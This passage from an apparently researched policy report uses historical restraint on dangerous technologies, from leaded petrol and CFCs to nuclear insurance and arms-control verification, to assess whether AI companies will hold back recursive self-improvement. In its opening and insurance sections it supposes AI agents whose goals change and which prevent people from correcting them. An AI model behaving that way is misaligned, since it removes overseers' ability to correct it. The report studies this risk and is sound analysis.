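Learning from accidents also requires that people can recover from them. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killing 583 people. Others could still study the collision, change how pilots and controllers spoke to each other, and go on flying. The same approach could work for AI agents that make limited mistakes, especially if companies reported them promptly. It would not work for an AI that changed its goals and became able to prevent people from correcting it, because people might not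 recover from the first such accident.

### The ban on supersonic flight

Aviation law has rarely stopped a technology altogether. One exception began in 1973, when the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. A supersonic plane creates a sonic boom that reaches the ground all along its route. In 1964 the government tested the public's tolerance by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, creating more than 1,200 booms in six months. About a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. Aerospace America traces the ban to public complaints about noise and damage from military flights.

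The ban was imposed restraint, but it limited only where companies could use supersonic planes, not whether they could build them. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, flew passengers across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, largely because they used so much fuel and could fly at full speed only over the sea. Congress had already stopped funding an American competitor in 1971, partly because of its cost, so the ban did not have to hold back a powerful industry.

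By the 2020s several companies wanted to try again, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The agency's proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight*, would instead allow any speed as long as the boom raised the air pressure at ground level by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot (FAA, 2026). Concorde's boom was about 18 times as strong. A plane can stay within the limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound, so that the warmer air below bends the boom back up before it reaches the ground. The FAA published the proposal on 2 July 2026 and gave the public until 17 August to comment, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens (2026).

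The FAA says that it meant the ban to protect people from sonic booms, not to limit speed itself, and that the technology has improved. That is a good reason to replace the ban with a noise limit. But the agency also says it wants the United States to lead the world in supersonic flight, which has little to do with noise. The old rule lasted 53 years under unusually favourable conditions, since everyone below could hear a violation and few companies stood to gain much from repealing it.

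## When have companies given up a profitable but dangerous product?

Boeing's crashes happened in public, and investigators traced them to its software within months. Other products cause harm slowly, mostly to people who never bought them. Leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer are the best-known examples. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, led the development of both, and DuPont manufactured both. The makers of leaded petrol defended it for half a century, but DuPont agreed to give up the ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after scientists first warned about them.

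### Leaded petrol

In a car engine, some of the fuel can explode before the flame reaches it, which engineers call knocking. In December 1921 Midgley's team found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon, at a cost of about a penny, prevented knocking. Ethyl alcohol also worked, but it had to make up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel. Midgley estimated in 1923 that the lead additive could earn General Motors about $36 million a year.

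People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and several scientists wrote to General Motors before sales began. One chemist called tetraethyl lead "a creeping and malicious poison" (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*). When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger in 1922, Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". The fuel went on sale in February 1923.

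The first known victims were the workers who made the additive. In October 1924, men at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began hallucinating and turned violent, and five died within a week. Including earlier and later deaths at General Motors and DuPont plants, Kovarik counts at least 19 deaths, while The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* gives 17. Midgley poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel.

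In May 1925 the Public Health Service held a conference in Washington on leaded gasoline. The companies argued that they had no alternative to lead, although Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend that its own managers rated as good or better. A Standard Oil executive compared the lead additive to "a gift from heaven". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, told the industry to find something other than lead.

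The companies suspended sales of leaded gasoline while a committee of seven medical experts investigated. The committee had only a few months and studied a small number of garage and filling station workers. To judge the public's exposure, it relied on a company test in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that the danger might grow if the fuel became widespread and said research must continue (Howell, Chesney and colleagues, 1926, in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*).

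Research continued, but the industry paid for it. For about 40 years the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, the medical director of the company that sold the lead additive. He argued that lead was natural in the human body and harmless below a threshold, which he put at 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood for children. By the early 1990s American health officials were using a threshold of 10 micrograms.

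The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who kept finding lead contamination in the samples he was using to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He lost research funding and nearly lost his job. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman measured lead in schoolchildren's teeth and found that children with more lead did worse at school.

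By then leaded petrol had a commercial problem too. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut other pollutants by 90 percent, and General Motors wanted to do this with catalytic converters, but lead ruins them. The company had sold its share of the additive business in 1962, so it could favour unleaded fuel at little cost. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce lead gradually. The additive makers sued and won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed the decision in 1976, holding that the agency could act before anyone had proved harm.

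The amount of lead in American petrol fell by more than 98 percent between 1970 and 1986. The average blood lead level of children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. The change took longer elsewhere, and Type Investigations (2000) found companies still selling the lead additive abroad. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the fuel first went on sale.

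### Why customers and courts did not stop it

Leaded gasoline made drivers' engines run more smoothly but exposed everyone nearby to lead. Even well-informed customers had little reason to switch to another fuel, because switching would hardly have protected them or their children from the exhaust of other cars.

Winning damages in court would also have been difficult, because a family would have had to show that lead from petrol had injured their child and that a particular company was responsible. The injury might be a slightly lower test score years later, and lead also came from paint, food and water. The companies controlled the research, which made the injury and its cause even harder to prove.

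The companies responded differently to the poisoning of their own workers. Those deaths were sudden and easy to trace. New Jersey shut the plant, and the companies made production safer. The same managers did nothing about the chemical's less visible danger. AI agents whose goals slowly changed could present a similar problem, especially if the developer held most of the evidence and customers were happy with the product.

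### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed much safer than leaded petrol. They are not poisonous in ordinary use, and companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. But in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then attacks the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation:

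Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom that starts the first reaction comes out of the second one unchanged, so it can destroy many more ozone molecules.

DuPont had about half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but meanwhile asked Congress to wait two or three years and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe how DuPont's customers moved faster. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC sprays.

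European governments rejected such a ban, and American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. DuPont had found possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s new reports predicted much less ozone loss, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont stopped funding its work on substitutes, because customers would not pay more while CFCs were still available.

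In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's scientists concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and in September the company endorsed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in production by the end of the century.

DuPont still did not accept a complete phase-out. *Du Pont*, a critical history by Greenpeace, quotes the company as saying that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within about a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch.

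DuPont said that it had based its decision on science, and one of its officials testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this account, noting that CFCs were no longer very profitable and that DuPont expected to sell substitutes at five to ten times the price, with fewer competitors. But the substitutes would find a market only if governments restricted CFCs, which were cheaper. Smith (1998) also concludes that DuPont put its shareholders first throughout.

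Substitutes were therefore important, but they can't be the whole explanation, since DuPont had shelved them when the threat of regulation faded. The effect of regulation is harder to separate from that of science, because predicted ozone losses fell at about the time political pressure eased, and the discovery of the ozone hole revived both. Pielke also notes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that a 1977 American law favoured action on ozone even while the science was uncertain. A single cause would be too simple an explanation, but regulation seems to have mattered most to DuPont's decision because it turned an expensive sacrifice into a business opportunity.

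### Which companies moved first

Johnson Wax is the clearest case of a company that acted before any national rule bound its rivals. Its unilateral restraint was real, but it gave up little, because it sold the contents of the can and could change the propellant without losing its business. It also won publicity for the change.

DuPont also announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, before any law required it to stop completely. But the Montreal Protocol already limited its competitors, and stricter limits seemed likely. Someone at ICI, a British competitor, said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would disappear. DuPont had supported the treaty partly because American officials could assure it that European producers would not gain an advantage. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs as a plausible but uninvestigated example of actors resisting a tempting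 technology, a description that fits Johnson Wax better than DuPont.

General Motors and Standard Oil left the lead additive business in 1962, before any rule forced them to. But they sold it to another company that kept making the additive, so their exit protected nobody. An AI company that gave up a dangerous project but sold the research to a competitor would achieve just as little.

The American ban on CFC sprays bound every producer in the United States equally, yet production still shifted abroad. A national rule on recursive self-improvement, where companies fear losing their lead, might similarly do little to ease a race with foreign developers.

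### How insurance restrains companies

Insurance can make a company pay for a danger before anyone gets hurt. The insurer estimates the chance of a loss and charges accordingly, so a safer company pays less. The insurer may also inspect the premises, demand changes or refuse cover. This works well for fires and car crashes, which happen often enough for insurers to know roughly what they cost.

Nuclear power was much harder to insure. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, but few wanted to risk an accident that could bankrupt them. A 1957 government study estimated that a large accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, according to Multinational Monitor (1986). Private insurers would cover only $60 million, less than 1 percent of that damage.

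The market did restrain companies in the case of nuclear power. Chief Justice Burger later described, in a Supreme Court opinion, the industry's "categorical unwillingness" to take part without a limit on its liability. Congress wanted reactors, so in 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million and the government the other $500 million.

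The companies had reason to exaggerate their reluctance. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study written for an industry group, reports that when the government's power to indemnify its nuclear contractors lapsed in 1987, the University of California and two other contractors renewed their contracts with weaker protection, while General Electric refused a contract on those terms. So some companies were willing to walk away, though perhaps not all of them.

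Today each American nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. That brings total coverage to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.

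Critics call the liability cap a subsidy that lets nuclear companies avoid the full cost of their risks. A lower court ruled that it encouraged irresponsibility, but in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978) the Supreme Court disagreed, because reactors still needed licences and an accident would be very expensive for the owner. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 supports the point about expense. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the clean-up cost about $973 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But the owner's loss from a wrecked reactor does not grow with the number of people the accident harms.

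Sharing the bill also gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that the industry's inspection body once helped force out a utility's chief executive by sending his board and the regulator warnings the utility had not acted on.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Even without a legal cap on liability, a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion sells a product with a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A precaution costing $600 million a year would halve that chance.

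- The precaution would save society an expected $5 billion a year, which is 0.5 percent of $1 trillion.
- It would save the firm only $50 million a year, which is 0.5 percent of $10 billion.

The firm will not spend $600 million on the precaution to save $50 million, even if the law makes it liable for all the harm. But suppose it must also carry $200 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $2 billion a year without the precaution and $1 billion with it. The firm then takes the precaution, because spending $600 million saves it $1 billion.

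Trout proposes a similar scheme for catastrophic harms from the most advanced AI models, combining compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. He does not single out recursive self-improvement or goal revision. He suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would mostly make companies scale back their activity rather than take more care. He also argues that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, and that a premium would make them consider someone else's estimate.

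Probably no one would sell $200 billion of cover, which is 400 times the $500 million that private insurers offer for a nuclear site after almost 70 years of experience. Trout expects insurers to pool their money and governments to deal with risks that nobody can insure. But if the government pays, it also has to charge the company for the risk or insist on precautions. Otherwise the company has little more reason to be careful than before.

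The insurer must also tell careful companies from careless ones. Nuclear insurers do this by sending engineers to inspect reactors. An AI insurer could check a developer's security and testing, but it would have no history of losses from goal revision and no reliable way to inspect a model's goals. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that the parties might disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". That would be a particular problem if an agent's goals had changed gradually, over several versions, before anyone noticed the damage.

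## What separated restraint that held from restraint that failed?

Governments and companies have given up dangerous technologies for very different reasons. Because a single case can support almost any theory about why, several researchers have compared many cases. Their writing on AI covers military uses or dangerous AI in general, not goal revision or recursive self-improvement specifically.

### When weapons bans succeed

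In the CNAS study of arms control, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth review attempts to ban or limit weapons from ancient times to the present. They build on two earlier lists of what makes a weapon easy or hard to control. Sean Watts names six properties: how effective the weapon is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military hospitals can treat the wounds, how much it upsets the existing order, and how notorious it is. Rebecca Crootof's eight factors apply only to bans and include features of the ban itself, such as how clearly it is worded and which countries join. Both Watts and Crootof treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor, since governments rarely give up a weapon that does something nothing else can.

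Scharre and Lamberth reduce these lists to two questions. The first is whether governments want a limit, which depends on how the weapon's military value compares with its horror or the instability it causes. The second is whether a limit is feasible, which depends on whether the line is clear, whether countries can comply and see whether others do, and how many countries must agree. Governments between the world wars wanted to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships, but their rules required a submarine to get a ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Submarines had no room for the crew and were easy to destroy on the surface, so navies soon abandoned the rules in wartime. Complete bans have generally done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

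Most of the bans that held covered weapons of little military value, but poison gas is a partial exception. Gas is useful even when it kills nobody, because it forces the enemy to fight in masks. Armies have mostly refrained from using it since the First World War, partly because they feared retaliation in kind. Fear of retaliation can restrain armies even without a treaty. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers caught with one. Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has made little or no difference to whether countries kept it.

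Maas has collected a broader set of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. He rates the strength of the restraint by his own judgement and says many of the cases need much more investigation. His Verfassungsblog essay describes some of them. A Soviet committee stopped work on an early national computer network. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner.

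Nobody can decide against an idea they haven't had, so the flying shuttle isn't an example of restraint, and the number of real cases is probably well below 160. Maas identifies some features that seem to have helped actors hold back unilaterally. The technology took a long time to build, with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable to sell along the way, or one institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. He thinks these features are weak or missing in AI.

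### Geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where people gave up something valuable because of ethical concerns or harm to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking around, then pick promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger.

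Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. By Heninger's figures, it could provide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists largely avoided the subject until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. Two years later the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold, but small campaign groups still stopped outdoor experiments. Opponents object that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but doing so would require the experiments they oppose.

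Limits on deployment can also hold back development. After nuclear power reached the market, Italy banned it, and safety oversight in the United States made plants about ten times more expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity had cut the cost of new plants by a steady fraction. After that, companies built fewer plants and so learned less about building them cheaply and safely.

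In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethics boards are blamed if a volunteer dies but hardly at all if a delay kills people elsewhere, so they have a strong incentive to reject such trials.

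AI Impacts values what was given up in two of these cases in the trillions of dollars, but no company would have earned that much. A vaccine maker that finished a month sooner would not have earned much more, and the cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone, not just the plant's owner. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation. They do show that social disapproval, especially with a regulator behind it, can stop something worth a great deal to society, but it is much less clear that disapproval could stop something worth as much to the company selling it.

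### When inspections reveal too much

Rivals who agree to hold back usually want to check on each other, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that checking also creates a danger. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack it.

In their model, country B could arm in secret and country A wants to prevent it. In each period B can pay a cost *k* to try, and it succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when B lets inspectors see more. Let *G* be how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught and punished it. Let *S* be what the two countries save by keeping a deal instead of racing or fighting, all of which A could offer B as a reward for complying. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to later payoffs,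 B will not cheat if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, either because A catches B or because B succeeds and the weapon becomes known. The right side is what B can expect to gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 10 percent. The deal then works if A would detect at least 33 percent of attempts in each period. If B becomes better at building the weapon and *λ* rises to 20 percent, A would have to detect at least 88 percent of attempts.

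There is also an upper limit, because the more B shows, the more A learns about B's weaknesses, until A would do better to attack than to keep the deal. If that happens when *τ* passes 60 percent, a deal is possible in the slower case with *τ* between 33 and 60 percent, but in the faster case no level of inspection satisfies both countries. If inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

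After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States could not be sure that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes unless inspectors could go almost anywhere, including Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. But that access could also have endangered Saddam. He lived in the palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the programmes and keeping him alive. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

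In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving way to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing site visits, which senior American officials took as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Their suspicion was partly justified, because Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Still, Iraq and the United States would both have been better off with a deal than with the war that began in 2003.

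Negotiators can sometimes solve the problem by designing inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later proposed monitoring a single Soviet plant with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987. However, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that while small satellites and AI can help a country monitor an agreement, the information they collect may also give it a military advantage.

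### Telling a weapon from a civilian product

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this trade-off worst. They look at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is everywhere, they will see many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies, counting some more than once because they changed over time, and studied 29 episodes in all. The pattern was roughly this:

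| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits, with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: limits, checked from a distance or by restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: limits, with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since about 1970: almost no limits |

Satellites moved from the group of technologies that was easiest to restrain to the group that was hardest. In the 1960s they did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore banned nuclear weapons in orbit without setting up inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons.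 Close inspection might have settled such arguments, but it would have revealed far more than whether a craft was a weapon, because ordinary military forces and many businesses had come to depend on satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing this information could "create an unacceptable risk".

Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the same period the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on missiles, so bad relations alone can't explain the failure. As with anti-satellite technology, civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart. But an inspector in a uranium plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why so many governments accept nuclear inspections.

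Vaynman and Volpe find only one agreement in the worst group, the Biological Weapons Convention. They count it in their theory's favour because it has no working verification, but a critic could fairly count it against the theory because governments did sign it. They also measure agreements rather than restraint. CNAS lists anti-satellite weapons as a case where the superpowers held back without a treaty, although both tested some.

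### The main cases compared

The ratings below are judgements, and a historian could dispute several of them.

| Case | Useful to its owner | Substitute | Chokepoint | Violations visible | Capable actors | Who bears the harm | Power to punish | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear-armed states | Very | An ally's protection, for some | Fissile material | Often | Dozens | Mostly enemies | Over dependent states | Mostly |
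| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Very | Atomic bombs | None | Yes, in tests | Two | Mostly enemies | None | No |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Somewhat | Retaliation | None | Yes | Two | Both sides | Rival can add missiles | For 30 years |
| Blinding lasers | Slightly | Dazzlers | None | If widely used | Many | Enemy soldiers | Weak | Yes |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Slightly | Ballistic missiles | None | Yes, in tests | Two | Owner's people too | None | US yes, Russia no |
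| Biological weapons | Slightly | Nuclear weapons, for some | None | Rarely | Many | Enemies and people near the plants | Weak | US yes, Soviet Union no |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Very | A short wait | Research grants | In open laboratories | Many | Scientists, then the public | Funders, later | For seven months |
| Gene-edited babies | Slightly | Safer methods | None | After a birth | Many | The children | Courts, afterwards | Mostly |
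| Unsafe airliners | Somewhat | Safer designs | None | After crashes | Few | Passengers | Strong | Mostly |
| Leaded petrol | Very | Other fuel blends | None | Slowly | Few | The public | Unused until 1973 | No, for 50 years |
| CFCs | Very | Costlier chemicals | None | Partly | Few | Everyone | From 1978 in the US | After 1987 |

Restraint often held with little enforcement when a technology was of little use, but restraint on very useful technologies lasted only if someone could punish violators. The pause on recombinant DNA research is a partial exception, though it delayed scientists by only a few months.

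Visibility and the number of actors seem to matter less. The hydrogen bomb was more visible than biological weapons and fewer actors could build it, so it should have been easier to restrain. Yet the United States built the hydrogen bomb and gave up biological weapons. Verification does little to make rivals want to stop, though it can help those who already do.

The table omits friendly relations because the United States and the Soviet Union reached many of their agreements as enemies. War on the Rocks also finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

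In two rows of the table, restraint held in one country and failed in another, although the weapon was much the same. This is probably because a weapon of little military value can still benefit the people who decide whether to pursue it, as the Soviet germ programme benefited its scientists and officials and the nuclear-powered missile benefits Russia's president. Outsiders can easily misjudge these benefits.

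Having a substitute for a weapon isn't always enough for restraint to hold. A substitute helps most when it still seems adequate even if a rival builds the weapon. Nixon renounced biological weapons partly because he thought nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent, whereas Truman pursued the hydrogen bomb partly because he doubted that atomic bombs would be enough if the Soviets built one.

Leaded petrol and CFCs look similar in the table, but governments took much longer to restrict lead, probably because the lead industry controlled the research. Governments can make little use of their power to punish companies when only those companies know about the harm they are causing.

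Judged by these conditions, an AI deliberately designed to choose its own goals belongs with the technologies of little use. Recursive self-improvement belongs with the hydrogen bomb, and goal revision that emerges as a side effect belongs with leaded petrol.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The table has eleven cases and seven conditions. Even if each condition could only be present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the cases cover fewer than a tenth of them. Several of the cases also involve the same two Cold War rivals. With so little evidence, a pattern found in hindsight will probably seem stronger than it is.

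Research on AI governance often relies on only one of these histories. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and found 43. They cover the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz argues that even though AI is very different from nuclear technology, the comparison can be useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and offers warnings about what fails. For example, one work in the review found that the physicist Leo Szilard had limited success at best in persuading colleagues to keep fission research secret before the atomic bomb existed.

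But the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can test how it would have gone without Hiroshima. Hatz also included only works that made recommendations for AI or reducing its risks. The review therefore shows how researchers use nuclear history but doesn't establish whether their lessons are correct.

Other weaknesses in the evidence make restraint look rarer than it was. Histories cover wars and new weapons, but they may mention a quietly rejected proposal only in a footnote or not at all. Maas adds that people often assume an abandoned project could never have worked, even when its sponsors gave it up because of the risks, which makes a decision to hold back look like a technical failure.

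Researchers can also overestimate how common and how principled restraint was by taking stated motives at face value. A government that drops a weapon because it is expensive may prefer to say that it acted on principle, and a company may credit science for a decision that also suited its shareholders. Secret violations also make restraint look more common than it was. A 1985 survey of arms control could easily have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, while tens of thousands of people were working in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

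The way researchers choose cases also exaggerates how common restraint is. Maas and AI Impacts searched for cases of restraint, so their lists can't show how often it happens. 160 cases would be a success rate of 80 percent if people had seriously considered 200 dangerous technologies, but only 1.6 percent if they had considered 10,000. Maas concludes that the record is better than rational self-interest would predict, but that is hard to judge without knowing the total. The CNAS study has a milder form of this problem because it covers only weapons that somebody tried to control, and nobody tried to control most military technologies.

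Vaynman and Volpe tried to avoid favouring their own theory. In their appendix, they rate computer chips and high-performance computers as very widely used and their military uses as hard to tell from civilian ones, and no agreement between rivals limits either technology. Including these technologies would have made the theory look stronger, but they left them out because chips and computers are not weapons in themselves and governments had little reason to limit them.

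Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out, but they affect some cases more than others. Secret violations are most likely where they are hardest to detect, so a country's apparent restraint over biological weapons is weaker evidence of compliance than the absence of soldiers blinded by lasers.

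## Have AI companies held back when it cost them?

AI companies have a stronger reason to pursue recursive self-improvement than almost any other dangerous project, because a company whose AI speeds up its research can overtake its rivals at everything else. In 2026, several of these companies warned that recursive self-improvement could end badly while they handed more of their own research to AI. Their conduct shows how far companies will hold back when they have a strong incentive to proceed.

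### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that by May its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's systems, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the company's newest model, Mythos Preview, let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold and fourfold figures both overstate the real gain.

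Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation group METR has argued that eight times as much code need not mean a similar gain in research. If half of a ten-day project is coding and AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project still takes 5.6 days, so the work goes less than twice as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests every new model by having it make a small training program run faster. Claude achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude is weaker at deciding what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong path, and its best model proposed a better next step in 64 percent of them. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models proposed a better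 step only about 20 percent of the time.

The most thorough outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

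METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than about 2 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's staff also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

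The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In August the company said in a public report that it had not reached that threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

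In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But a month later, its new chief credited recursive self-improvement for the recovery of Gemini, the company's main model, as DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reported. He may have used the term for any help that AI gives in building the next model. He also had reason to repair the company's reputation, since the research firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab.

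No company has publicly shown full recursive self-improvement. These figures also measure ability, so they cannot reveal whether any model's goals have changed.

### From a promise to pause to a promise to go slower

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this unilateral promise in February 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a campaign group's case against the company, says Anthropic also removed important tripwires for recursive self-improvement. By METR's measurements, the company's progress had already begun to speed up, so it gave up the promise around the time keeping it might have become expensive.

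In June, Anthropic made a weaker promise in the same paper as its research figures, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Nobody has yet built the means to verify this, so for now the promise does not constrain the company. Anthropic made it days after confidentially filing to go public. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*.

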